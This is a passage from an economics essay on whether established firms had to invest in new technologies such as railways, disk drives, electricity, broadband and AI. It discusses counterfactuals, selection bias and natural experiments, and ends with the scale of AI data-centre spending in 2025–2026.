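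The companies that replaced them were often just as old. The 2018 list has 388 industrial companies, and 137 of them date from the 1880s to the 1910s. Only 45 of those 137 were among the 388 largest in 1955, and 17 more had split off from a 1955 leader or bought one. The other 75 were already decades old in 1955 but became leaders later. Much of the growth therefore went to old firms that were not yet large, which a count of new firms or a list of former leaders would miss.

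Few service companies, by contrast, were very large before the 1970s, and most of today's largest date from the 1960s to the 1980s. In retail and wholesale trade, newer companies have regularly displaced older ones, so the average age of the leaders has stayed at 60 to 70 years. Whether new or old firms captured the growth depended heavily on the industry.

The historian Leslie Hannah followed leading firms for even longer. *Marshalls Trees and the Global Forest* (1997) traces the firms that were the world's 100 largest industrial companies at the start of the period, from 1912 to 1995. Like Birkinshaw's sample, the 1912 list includes forgotten firms, such as Central Leather, as well as famous ones. *Die Überlebenschancen der Großen* (1998) reports that just over half were still independent companies in 1995, but nearly three quarters had disappeared or shrunk, and only about a fifth were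 still among the world's 100 largest.

U.S. Steel was the largest firm in 1912, with 221,025 workers. If it had kept pace with the stock market, it would have been worth $90.5 billion in 1995, but it was worth $8.7 billion, even after merging with a large oil company. Of the dozen largest firms of 1912, only General Electric, Exxon and Shell stayed in the top dozen throughout the century, according to Kay's *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far*.

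Hannah's measure of growth is demanding. It adjusts a firm's value for the rise in American share prices, which averaged 6 per cent a year, and not just for inflation, which averaged about 4 per cent. A firm whose value only kept up with inflation for 83 years would appear to have shrunk by about four fifths. The measure also leaves out dividends, so the owners of a shrinking firm may have done well.

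A few firms grew so much that the average overstates how well the typical 1912 leader did. BP and Procter & Gamble, for example, became eight or nine times as large by Hannah's measure. Events other than new technology also affected these firms between 1912 and 1995. Three were Russian and lost their businesses after the revolution, and governments nationalised others. Firms in older industries did worse on average than those in newer ones, but results varied more within industries than between them.

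## What would have happened to firms that did not invest

Judging whether a firm should have invested requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened if the firm had decided differently. U.S. Steel's decline after 1912 does not show that it should have invested more, because we don't know what it would have been worth if it had. We also don't know what firms that did invest, such as Microsoft, would have earned if they had not.

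### How Fogel priced an economy without railways

Economic historians often build a counterfactual by estimating what the next best alternative would have cost. Robert Fogel made this method famous with his work on American railways. Most historians in 1960 thought railways had been essential to the country's growth, and the freight figures looked like strong evidence. Boats carried six times as much freight as railways in 1851–52, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats.

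Fogel (1962) pointed out in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that these figures show only that railways were cheaper. When two services are close substitutes, a small difference in price can move most of the traffic, so we can't infer the size of the benefit from the size of the shift.

The next best alternative to railways was a combination of boats and wagons. Fogel compared the actual cost of moving farm products from Midwestern cities to the East and South in 1890 with what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same cities without railways. He called the difference the "social saving".

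According to Lance Davis's review of Fogel's 1964 book, the calculation covered wheat, corn, beef and pork. Fogel added the cost of lost cargoes, slower journeys and frozen canals to the price of water transport. The saving came to 0.6 per cent of national output. Railways saved more on shorter trips within regions, 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of output, but building more canals and better roads would have reduced that to 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Ignoring how people would have adapted would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent benefit. Fogel's upper estimate of railways' total contribution in 1890 was 5 per cent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*.

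These figures have weaknesses. Davis notes that Fogel never solved the mathematical problem he had set up to find the cheapest routes, and used his assumed answer instead. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's later research suggests that counting only transport costs may miss much of the gain, because railways let businesses expand.

A technology that benefits customers only slightly can still ruin a firm that doesn't invest in it, because the firm's rivals can use it. Fogel imagined a country where nobody had railways, which leaves out this competition. Suppose a canal company charges 1.00 to carry a load and spends 0.95 on it, and a railway offers to do it for 0.94. Shippers save only 6 per cent, but the canal company can't match the price without losing money on every load, so it may lose all its traffic.

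### How Igami modelled the disk-drive makers

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, took rivals' responses into account when he studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disk drives, which Christensen had also described. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly. Igami asked why incumbents were slower than entrants to make the smaller drive. Cannibalisation would slow incumbents down, pre-emption would speed them up, and differences in the cost of adopting could work either way.

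A draft of the paper, Igami (2013), uses data from annual industry reports covering 11 incumbents and 14 potential entrants between 1981 and 1998. In its model, an incumbent that makes only the old drive can, each year, close and sell its assets, carry on as before, or pay a one-off cost to make both drives from the following year. A potential entrant either pays to enter with the new drive or gives up. All firms look ahead and consider how their rivals are likely to respond.

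Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. This determines how many sales of old drives an incumbent would lose by offering new ones. He then calculated what each type of firm would earn with any number of competitors. Finally, he looked for the adoption costs that would make the firms' actual choices most likely. For example, if most incumbents stayed out even when they could expect large profits from the new drive, the estimated cost would be high.

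*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such models, reports an estimated adoption cost of $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion, about what a specialised maker such as Seagate spent on research in a year. Christensen's account suggests a cheaper investment, but a firm also had to build new assembly lines and learn to make the drives reliably in large numbers. Adopting cost incumbents less than entrants, so higher costs can't explain why incumbents were slower.

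Igami then simulated the industry several times, removing one influence each time.

| What Igami changed | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|
| Split each incumbent into two independent firms, one for each size of drive | The gap in adoption between incumbents and entrants shrank by 57 per cent |
| Made incumbents ignore the effect of their own adoption on entrants | 38 per cent fewer incumbents adopted in the long run |
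| Made adoption cost the same for incumbents and entrants (2013 draft) | At most two incumbents made both sizes at once, instead of about five |

Splitting the incumbents removes cannibalisation, because a firm that makes only new drives loses nothing when customers stop buying old ones. The published paper therefore attributes at least 57 per cent of the gap to cannibalisation, up from at least 51 per cent in the 2013 draft. In this industry, the pre-emption motive that Gilbert and Newbery identified pushed incumbents to adopt, but not strongly enough to offset the cannibalisation that Arrow identified.

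### Disk-drive makers that never adopted

The industry reports cover five sizes of drive, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank. By 1998 no firm made only 5.25-inch drives.

These firms needed to invest by the definitions used here, since they declined without the new drive. But for many of them, investing was no longer worth the cost. In the 2013 draft, an incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the 3.5-inch drive rose to 37 per cent a year in 1988, then fell to 1 per cent. About a dozen firms were already making the drive, and the profit left for one more would not have covered the cost of adopting it. An incumbent that missed the right moment therefore faced decline whether or not it invested.

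Staying with the old drive was not always a poor choice. In Igami (2011), an earlier draft, a firm that made only old drives was worth a relatively large amount in the early 1980s, but by 1988 it was worth less than the other types of firm. Part of its value came from the chance to adopt the new drive later. When Igami split the incumbents in two, the firms that could make only old drives closed suddenly because they could no longer adopt the new one.

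Firms that closed did not necessarily lose everything either. The 2013 draft estimates the average value of selling up at $4 billion, twice an incumbent's cost of adopting in 1981. This estimate is unreliable because it ranges from $1.4 billion to $12.5 billion, depending on how heavily the model discounts future profits.

Adopting did not guarantee a good return. In the simulated industry, drive makers spent $39.5 billion on adoption up to 1998, earned $9.4 billion in profits and raised $20 billion by selling their businesses. These figures leave out profits after 1998, which could have made up the difference. Buyers gained $127.7 billion over the same period. When Igami simulated a subsidy that paid all of the incumbents' adoption costs, more incumbents adopted, and they did so earlier, but more firms also closed.

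In the model, firms of the same type are identical except for chance differences in their costs, so it can't show whether a market leader could have waited longer than a small firm. Managers foresee demand and production costs perfectly, which rules out the forecasting mistakes that Christensen blamed. Igami inferred the adoption costs from firms' choices instead of taking them from company accounts, and he could not give a margin of error for them in the 2013 draft. Each simulation changes conditions for all the incumbents, so it does not show what one firm would have earned by staying out while its rivals behaved as before.

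### Kodak and Fujifilm

The disk-drive makers in the model can invest only in the new drive, but real firms can also invest in other things. Kodak and Fujifilm both made photographic film and lost most of that market to digital cameras. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) compares how they responded.

Kodak invested heavily in digital imaging. Christensen worked with the company on its plan and praised how it carried it out. For a time, Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 per cent of the market, but it went bankrupt in 2012. Fujifilm developed some digital cameras too, but it also used its knowledge of chemistry to move into products that need high-quality thin films, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 Fujifilm was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras made up about 5 per cent of that, or roughly $1 billion.

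King reports criticisms from Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive and one of Christensen's co-authors on *Innovation Killers*. Shih argues that Kodak had enormous technical advantages in film but none in digital sensors or electronics, so it should have looked for other uses for its expertise, as Fujifilm did. He also argues that Kodak overestimated the value of winning the camera market. Digital cameras brought no repeat sales comparable to film, so digital imaging was a small business with narrow margins. It could not support the obligations Kodak had taken on as a much larger company.

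The histories of Kodak and Fujifilm are evidence against two parts of the argument, often made using Kodak, that film companies had to invest in digital imaging or die. The argument assumes that film companies needed to invest, that investing was enough to save them, and that the money had to go into the new technology. Kodak invested heavily in digital imaging, led its market for a time and still went bankrupt, which is evidence that investing was not enough. Fujifilm survived even though most of its later business had little to do with digital cameras, which suggests that the money did not have to go into the new technology.

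Neither company is a good test of the first claim, because both invested. A film company that did nothing would certainly have shrunk as its customers stopped buying film, but we would also need to know how much its owners could have earned from film in the meantime. If Kodak had stayed out of digital imaging, it would have saved the money it spent there, but its old obligations might still have bankrupted it.

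King compares Kodak and Fujifilm to criticise Christensen's advice, but two companies can't show how often Fujifilm's approach works. King does not say how much each company invested, and Fujifilm may have spent as much on its new businesses as Kodak did on digital imaging. Fujifilm's survival therefore does not show that a firm in this position can avoid heavy investment.

### Running down the old business

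In 1983 Kathryn Harrigan and Michael Porter described four strategies for a firm whose market is shrinking. It can try to become the leading survivor, concentrate on a part of the market that will last, harvest the business, or sell it early. Harvesting is the closest to not investing. The firm cuts spending on research, new equipment and advertising, and pays the money to its owners while the business lasts.

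Suppose a firm earns 100 this year from an old product, and its profit will fall by 15 per cent a year if it does nothing. It can instead spend 500 on the new technology and earn 70 a year indefinitely. Its owners could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere.

| | Runs down the old business | Invests 500 in the new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first year | 100 | 70 |
| Profit in the tenth year | 23 | 70 |
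| Value today of all future profits | 435 | 875 |
| Value after the cost of investing | 435 | 375 |

The owners are 60 better off if the firm runs down its old business, but after ten years it will earn only a third as much as it would have with the new technology. A historian who compared it with a similar firm that had invested would probably call it a failure, especially if the comparison used tenth-year profit or sales and left out the money the owners had already received.

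As in the earlier cash-flow example, the result depends on how fast the old profits fall. If they fell by more than about 19 per cent a year, the firm would do better to invest.

The owners also have to receive the money. If managers keep it and spend it on poor projects, the owners get neither a lasting business nor the cash. Even if the owners do well, employees may not, because a firm that doesn't invest may have closed most of its factories in ten years, while one that invests will still need workers. Managers who care about their own jobs or their staff may therefore prefer to invest even when shareholders would be better off if they didn't.

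Whether a firm can run down a business profitably depends partly on its competitors. Suppose two firms each earn 50 in a market that is about to shrink by 40 per cent. If one of them leaves and prices hold, the other can earn 60, more than it did before the decline. If both stay and cut prices to keep their factories busy, neither may earn anything. Harrigan and Porter argued that a price war is more likely when leaving is expensive, for instance because the firms' factories have no other use. Large pension commitments can have the same effect, since a firm still owes them after it closes the business.

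Selling early avoids this problem, but only if the buyer is more optimistic than the seller. The owner of a film business would have got much more for it in 1995 than in 2005. But to sell at the right time, the owner would have had to predict the decline before most people did, and by selling too soon would have given up years of good profits.

### Retreating to a niche

A firm can also keep its old technology and sell it to fewer customers. In 2010 Ron Adner and Daniel Snow argued that this can be a sensible choice rather than a failure of management. A new technology first attracts the customers who were least satisfied with the old one. Those who remain may have good reasons to prefer the old product and may be willing to pay more for it. Swiss watchmakers, for example, lost much of the ordinary market to cheap quartz watches but still sell expensive mechanical ones.

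Suppose a watchmaker sells 100,000 watches a year and makes 10 on each before paying 400,000 in fixed costs such as rent and management. It earns 600,000. It then loses 95 per cent of its customers to quartz watches, but the other 5,000 will pay enough for it to make 100 on each watch. If its fixed costs stay the same, it earns only 100,000. If it moves to a smaller factory and cuts its fixed costs to 100,000, it earns 400,000, which is two thirds of its old profit.

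This strategy therefore requires a firm to shrink on purpose, and a company with long leases or large debts can't easily cut its fixed costs by three quarters. The niche may also have room for only one or two firms, so the strategy may work for some incumbents but not all. Closing factories and developing higher-priced products also costs money, though it may cost far less than entering the new market.

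Old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, according to the American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021). An old product can keep a niche only while it gives some customers something the new one lacks. Makers of 5.25-inch disk drives had little chance of finding such a niche because their buyers were mostly computer manufacturers, who cared mainly about size, capacity and price. Once the smaller drive was good enough, these buyers had little reason to keep buying the larger one. Newspapers that relied on classified advertising had a similar problem once Craigslist arrived.

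## Why data on firms rarely separate need from opportunity

Igami had to model the disk-drive makers' choices because no firm can both adopt a technology and not adopt it. Researchers with records of many firms can instead compare those that invested with those that did not. This comparison is misleading if the two groups would have fared differently even without the investment.

Suppose 50 of 100 firms have good prospects and grow by 6 per cent a year whatever they do, while the other 50 do not grow. Firms with good prospects are more likely to invest in a new technology.

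| | Firms that invest | Firms that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Good prospects, growing 6 per cent a year | 40 | 10 |
| Poor prospects, not growing | 10 | 40 |
| Average growth | 4.8 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

Firms that invest could grow four times as fast as the rest even if the investment did nothing, because firms with better prospects are more likely to invest. Statisticians call this problem selection. A researcher who could compare firms with similar prospects would then find no difference in growth, but data rarely record what those prospects depend on, such as good management. The UK Data Service, describing research on broadband, warns that successful firms "run by more proficient managers" may have been more likely to adopt it.

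Selection can also hide a real benefit. If 10 firms with good prospects and 40 with poor ones invest, and investing adds 2 percentage points to growth, investors grow by an average of 3.2 per cent and the others by 4.8 per cent, so investing looks harmful. This problem is especially relevant to whether firms needed to invest, because those that did may already have been in trouble.

One remedy is to compare each firm with itself before and after it adopts. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) does this for 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that did not. This method accounts for lasting differences between mills, such as a good location, but not for changes that coincided with electrification, such as the arrival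 of a better manager.

Electrification was far from random in North Carolina. Steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones. Corporate factories were also more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, perhaps because corporations could raise money more easily. A mill without electricity may therefore have been short of money, which could have held it back in other ways too.

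### Whether spending or performance came first

A firm may also buy new technology because it is already doing well. Good performance then causes the spending, but a researcher who looks only at the correlation may conclude the reverse. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tried to separate the two directions of causation using sales records from a large software company. The records covered 623 large American firms from 1998 to 2005 and showed when a firm bought each system and when it began using it, often years later.

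If success leads firms to buy software, they should already be doing well when they buy it. If the software improves performance, the improvement should appear only once the system is running. Aral and colleagues compared buyers' sales per worker, both at purchase and once the system was running, with those of firms that had not yet bought it, adjusting for industry and year.

| System | Difference at purchase | Difference once in use |
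|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, which links a firm's internal records | About 1 per cent, not significant | 7 per cent |
| Supply chain management | 15 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Customer relationship management | 18 per cent | 42 per cent |

Firms normally bought the internal system first, and they were not unusually productive when they did. But firms that later bought the other two systems were already more productive when they bought them. Aral and colleagues conclude that causation ran both ways, as firms that succeeded with their first system reinvested in more. Selection therefore explains part of the large differences for the later systems, since firms that had failed with the first mostly did not buy another.

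The two dates do not rule out every other explanation. A manager who expects demand to rise in two years might order a system now, and sales would then rise at about the time the system started running. Managers also decide well before they buy. Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of network equipment, decided on its system in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and had it fully running in January 1997.

The first system also brought no significant increase in profit margins or return on assets, even though sales per worker rose. The system may have been a strategic necessity, with competition passing the savings to customers, or it may have cost about as much as it saved. The data aren't enough to tell which, because every firm in the sample was a customer of the software company and there are no firms that never bought a system to compare them with.

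Reverse causation may be a small problem in some data. *The Productivity of Information Technology Investments* reports that correcting for it and related biases lowered the estimated returns to technology spending by only about 10 per cent. But such corrections usually rely on firms' own past figures, which Aral and colleagues consider a weak basis for separating cause from effect.

### Firms and technologies missing from the record

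Case histories add another kind of selection, because writers choose firms that readers will find interesting. Suppose 100 established firms invest heavily in a new technology and 900 do not, and a tenth of each group fails, so investing makes no difference to survival. A writer who collects only successful investors and failed non-investors will find 90 of each, and investing will appear to determine which firms survive. The collection leaves out the 10 investors that failed and the 810 non-investors that survived.

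Accounts from customers have a similar bias. Aral and colleagues learned how firms used the software by reading more than 70 case histories in which firms described installing it. Firms whose installation was an expensive failure have less reason to describe it, so these histories are poor evidence of how often the software paid off.

Large samples have the opposite problem if they lose the firms that closed. Imagine 200 firms, each worth 100, half of which invest.

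| | Firms that invest | Firms that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that close | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Average value of the survivors | 110 | 100 |
| Average value of all firms, counting closed firms as zero | 99 | 60 |

A researcher who sees only the survivors will conclude that investing was an opportunity, because the surviving firms that did not invest held steady at 100. Including the closed firms shows that the average firm needed to invest. If owners of closed firms recovered money by selling their assets, the true average for firms that did not invest lies between the average for survivors alone and the average that counts closed firms as zero.

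Old records can make closures hard to identify. One North Carolina pottery appears as "Jug Town" in 1915 and as "W. M. Penland" in 1918, and Damron could match the two only because other sources describe the business. A researcher without those sources would have counted one closure and one new firm.

Two recent studies do count closures. *Urban-rural differences in the impact of digitalisation on SME survival* (2026) follows small and medium-sized British firms from 2015 to 2022. Firms that had invested in digital technology before the pandemic were more likely to survive it, but only in urban areas, where the effect was about as large as that of government Covid subsidies. This is some evidence that firms needed to invest, though those that did had chosen to, and lockdowns made digital sales unusually valuable.

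*The heterogeneous role of broadband access on establishment entry and exit* finds that broadband reduced business closures overall, but that the number of establishments fell in urban retail and in rural manufacturing and hospitality. An urban shop could have bought broadband and still lost its customers to online sellers. The net count does not show whether the businesses that closed had broadband.

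Failed technologies are missing from most histories too. Suppose five new technologies look equally promising, each costs 20 to adopt, and a firm without the eventual winner will lose 60. In hindsight, a firm could have spent 20 on the winner and avoided the loss of 60. Beforehand, adopting one technology gave it a one-in-five chance of avoiding that loss, worth 12 on average, which is less than the 20 it cost. Adopting all five would have cost 100, more than the loss itself, so the firm's best choice was to adopt none. Sood and Tellis reduced this problem by including every technology sold in their seven markets, but a study of electricity or the internet starts with a technology already known to have succeeded.

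### Natural experiments with broadband

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem when some firms get a technology before others by accident. In Norway, a public programme with limited funds brought broadband to different places at different times. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these differences in timing to compare firms with early and late access. Broadband raised the productivity and wages of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers, so a firm's gain probably depended on how skilled its workers were.

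A more unusual accident occurred in Hull, a city in north-east England that has had its own telephone company since the early twentieth century. The city kept the company in 1906 only because a chairman used a casting vote against selling it. The company offered broadband over telephone lines from 2000, but the national company, BT, did not equip many of its nearby exchanges until as late as 2005. For five years, a firm could sometimes get this service while a firm across the street could not.

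De Stefano, Kneller and Timmis (2014), in *The (Fuzzy) Digital Divide*, studied 11,074 plants in and around the Hull company's area from 2000 to 2004. In a simple comparison, broadband users were 28 per cent larger than non-users. They then compared plants on either side of the boundary. Being on Hull's side raised the chance of using broadband by about 10 percentage points in their main estimates. The difference was less than 100 points because some firms did not want broadband, and some on BT's side already had it through cable or expensive private lines.

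The estimated effect of using broadband was essentially the difference in outcomes at the boundary divided by the difference in broadband use. For example, if plants on Hull's side had 1 per cent more employees and were 10 percentage points more likely to use broadband, the estimated effect would be 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 per cent more employees.

De Stefano and colleagues found no reliable effect of broadband on employment, sales, productivity or closures. They checked that firms were not moving across the boundary to get broadband, and that the gap in broadband use disappeared once BT caught up. But their estimate divides the difference in outcomes between the two sides by 0.10, which multiplies any chance difference by ten, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

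Later work by the same economists did find effects on size. In *Broadband Infrastructure, ICT use and Firm Performance*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis used the length of cable between a firm and its telephone exchange. Broadband slows when the cable is longer than about two kilometres, so two firms in the same district could have quite different connections. Firms that used more computers because of a better connection had higher sales, and the effects were larger for small firms. A check using official data also found higher employment, but no significant effect on productivity.

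DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2023), in *The (fuzzy) digital divide*, extended the boundary comparison across the UK. They found that broadband made both urban and rural firms larger but did not raise output per worker. The effect on size was strongest in urban areas and concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries. The wider coverage makes this better evidence than the Hull study on whether broadband affected firms' size.

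All these experiments measure the effect on firms that adopted because access improved. Those firms did not include large ones that had already paid for private lines. The results are therefore better evidence about a small firm buying a cheap connection than about a large incumbent deciding whether to rebuild its business around the internet.

### Natural experiments with electricity

Early power companies could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants had better access to it. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used this difference in access to study manufacturing in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Places near hydroelectric plants may have had other advantages, so the researchers also compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little.

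Suppose that near a hydroelectric plant, productivity grows by 30 per cent in an energy-intensive industry and by 15 per cent in a less energy-intensive one, a gap of 15 points. Farther away, productivity in the same two industries grows by 20 and 15 per cent, a gap of 5 points. The method attributes the 10-point difference between the gaps to electricity. Any advantage that helps all industries near the plant equally doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the gap between them unchanged.

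Fiszbein and colleagues found gains from electricity as early as 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had raised productivity about 10 per cent more in energy-intensive industries than in industries that used little energy. When they compared industries without considering location, they found the long delay in gains that other historians describe. A factory far from a hydroelectric plant could have been right to keep its steam engine, so much of the apparent slowness of electrification may reflect a lack of cheap power rather than firms' reluctance to change.

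Their results also show that employment can be a poor measure of a firm's gain. Where firms had been small, output and employment grew along with productivity. Where firms had been large, employment did not grow. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that those firms used cheaper power to raise profit margins instead of output.

The data are totals for each industry in each county, because the census records of individual factories no longer exist. Productivity in a county's textile industry could have risen because its established mills bought motors or, with the opposite outcome for those mills, because they closed and new ones replaced them. The published tables also often left out industries with fewer than three factories in a city, so an industry that nearly disappeared could drop out of the data.

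### Why the measured gain is the same in both cases

Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would not separate need from opportunity. It measures

gain from access = change at firms with access − change at firms without it.

Suppose two rival firms each have sales of 100, and only one gets broadband. That firm may find new customers in other towns or take customers from its rival.

| Sales afterwards | New customers from other towns | Customers taken from the rival |
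|---|---|---|
| Firm with broadband | 120 | 110 |
| Firm without broadband | 100 | 90 |
| Measured gain | 20 | 20 |

The measured gain from broadband is 20 in both cases, although the firm without it has only missed an opportunity in the first and has declined in the second. In the second case, the measured gain also overstates what that firm could gain by adopting broadband, because matching its rival would probably only win back the 10 it lost. The British finding that broadband increased firms' size but not their productivity fits either case.

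Researchers usually also remove any change that all firms share in a given year, so that a recession, for example, does not distort the result. This improves their estimate of the gain but hides whether firms without the technology fell below their earlier level. Damron reports gains "relative to" factories that did not electrify, and Fiszbein and colleagues remove changes common to each industry and each county. Both choices suit the studies' purpose, which was to measure the benefits of electricity.

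Closures are an exception, because a plant that closes has fallen below its earlier level. About 9 per cent of the plants in the Hull study closed each year, and broadband had no detectable effect on that rate. This is modest evidence that firms could survive for a few years without broadband. Firms without it could still have shrunk, and they may have faced the least pressure early on, when few of their rivals had it. The comparison ended in 2005, when almost any rival could get a connection.

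### What spending reveals about motive

When outcomes are hard to interpret, other evidence includes what managers spent and why they said they spent it. The spending may not separate need from opportunity, because an investment can be worth the same to a firm that hopes to grow as to one that fears decline, as the example of Firms A and B showed. Both firms' financial accounts may therefore show the same purchase.

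Other managers may have no estimate and copy competitors. By 2002, more than three quarters of the world's 1,000 largest companies had installed one supplier's planning software, according to Aral and colleagues. Such wide adoption could mean that firms needed the software to compete, that it was profitable for nearly all of them, or that managers copied each other.

According to Aral and colleagues, a firm may also buy a system because it has a windfall to spend, wants to make it harder for rivals to compete, or expects a rise in demand that requires better planning. Scientific-Atlanta made its decision when a new chief executive arrived. Some firms in the sample bought a system and never used it, so spending does not prove that a firm adopted the technology.

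Managers' explanations for an investment can help, but managers have reason to give different explanations to different audiences. A manager who wants the board to approve a project may stress the danger of doing nothing, then describe the same project to investors as a source of growth. Even an honest explanation is evidence only of what the manager believed. The newspaper executives in Clark Gilbert's study, for example, disagreed about whether the same technology was a threat or an opportunity.

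A forecast of sales without the investment, written before the decision, would be more useful than a stated motive. Researchers could check such forecasts against actual sales at firms that then decided not to invest. But those firms might have decided against it because they expected little harm from not investing, so even if their forecasts were accurate, forecasts at firms that invested might not be.

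### Data that would tell them apart

Besides comparing similar firms whose access to the technology differed by accident, a better test would follow every firm from before the technology arrived, including those that later closed. It would report actual sales and profits as well as the differences between groups. It would also need to include some markets where no firm had access, to show how much of any decline came from rivals' use of the technology.

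For example, suppose every firm starts with sales of 100. In a town without broadband, sales rise to 102. In a similar town where half the firms have broadband, those firms reach 110 and the others fall to 94, a gap of 16. The unconnected firms are 6 below where they started and 8 below firms in the town without broadband. If they had reached 102 and the connected firms 118, the gap would still be 16, but broadband would have been an opportunity rather than a need.

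Some existing records come close to separating need from opportunity. The Hull data include employment and closures on both sides of a boundary that firms did not choose, so researchers could report how plants without broadband changed over five years. The North Carolina records identify individual mills and give the value of their output from 1912, although some of the largest may not have reported it. But the Hull boundary stopped mattering after those five years, and by 1926 only about one in six North Carolina mills operated without electricity, too few and perhaps too unusual to represent the rest.

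## Whether the historical record applies to investment in AI

According to one historical argument, today's large technology companies must invest heavily in AI because it is a general-purpose technology, and incumbents had to invest heavily in earlier ones or decline.

The executives who approve the spending tend to argue differently, by comparing the risk of investing too much with the risk of investing too little. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Access* podcast that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

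Both companies still act on this view. In October 2026, Alphabet said that its capital expenditure would rise substantially in 2027 (Luo, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*). Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast by $5 billion the same month (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

Whether the comparison of risks justifies investing depends on the size of the investment. Suppose an unnecessary investment wastes 100, while failing to make a necessary one loses 300. A firm should then invest if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that the investment is necessary. If the investment doubles to 200 and the possible loss stays the same, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. Spending has risen severalfold since Pichai spoke, so the same argument now requires more confidence that the investment is necessary.

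### From the history to the conclusion

AI probably counts as a general-purpose technology. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats it as one and observes that heavy investment typically comes before measurable productivity gains. Heavy investment doesn't confirm that the gains will arrive, however, because a bubble looks the same at this stage.

The claim that established firms had to invest heavily in earlier technologies is much weaker. Some had to invest, such as the disk-drive makers, but many factories kept their old line shafts for decades, and most large American workplaces made no advanced use of the internet in 2000.

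A firm can also need a technology without needing to build it. Textile mills needed electric power but could buy it from a utility. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds little connection between large American companies' use of AI and their capital expenditure, and suggests that most of them buy AI as a service. For firms that do, the history of railway and fibre companies applies mostly to their suppliers.

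The largest technology companies are harder to classify. Alphabet builds data centres, uses AI in its own products and owns a search engine that AI might replace. Luo reports that revenue from its cloud business, which rents computing to other firms, rose 103 per cent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Search revenue rose 12 per cent to $63.4 billion. AI looks like an opportunity for Alphabet in cloud computing. The company may also need AI to protect its search business, but search revenue kept growing while it invested, and nobody knows what that revenue would have been without the investment.

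### How large the AI build-out is

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports the capital expenditure of the five American companies that build most AI data centres. Their combined spending was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the forecast for the year at $755 billion. Fitzgerald gives newer forecasts for four of the five companies.

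| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in June | 2026, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | Not listed |

The October forecasts for the four companies total $720–740 billion, about 6 per cent more than the June figures for the same four. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. These figures include warehouses and offices as well as AI, and Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end in the middle of the calendar year, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

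Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of national output a year. On the paper's measure, investment in railways was 2.24 per cent a year from 1870 to 1890, and investment in telecommunications and fibre was 1.10 per cent a year from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

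These figures are less exact than they look. Van Nieuwerburgh said in October that he had compiled the historical estimates on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The estimates have also changed. His March draft put AI at 2.8 per cent, railways at 2.4 per cent over a slightly longer period and telecommunications at 0.8 per cent.

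The largest difference is that the railways and cables were built, while most of the AI spending is a projection. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital expenditure at 1.2 per cent of American output in 2025 and 2.4 per cent in 2026. If those figures covered the whole build-out, spending would have to average about 4.2 per cent over the remaining six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average. This comparison is rough because the companies' figures include spending abroad and omit smaller builders. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario already assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and never finish another 227 gigawatts that are planned.

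Van Nieuwerburgh also projects that the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The comparison with railways therefore helps us judge how much builders and their lenders could lose, but it can't show that any of the companies had to build.

### What the spending implies about expected gains

Managers who are spending this much presumably expect a large return. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to estimate how much managers think AI has raised the productivity of their investments.

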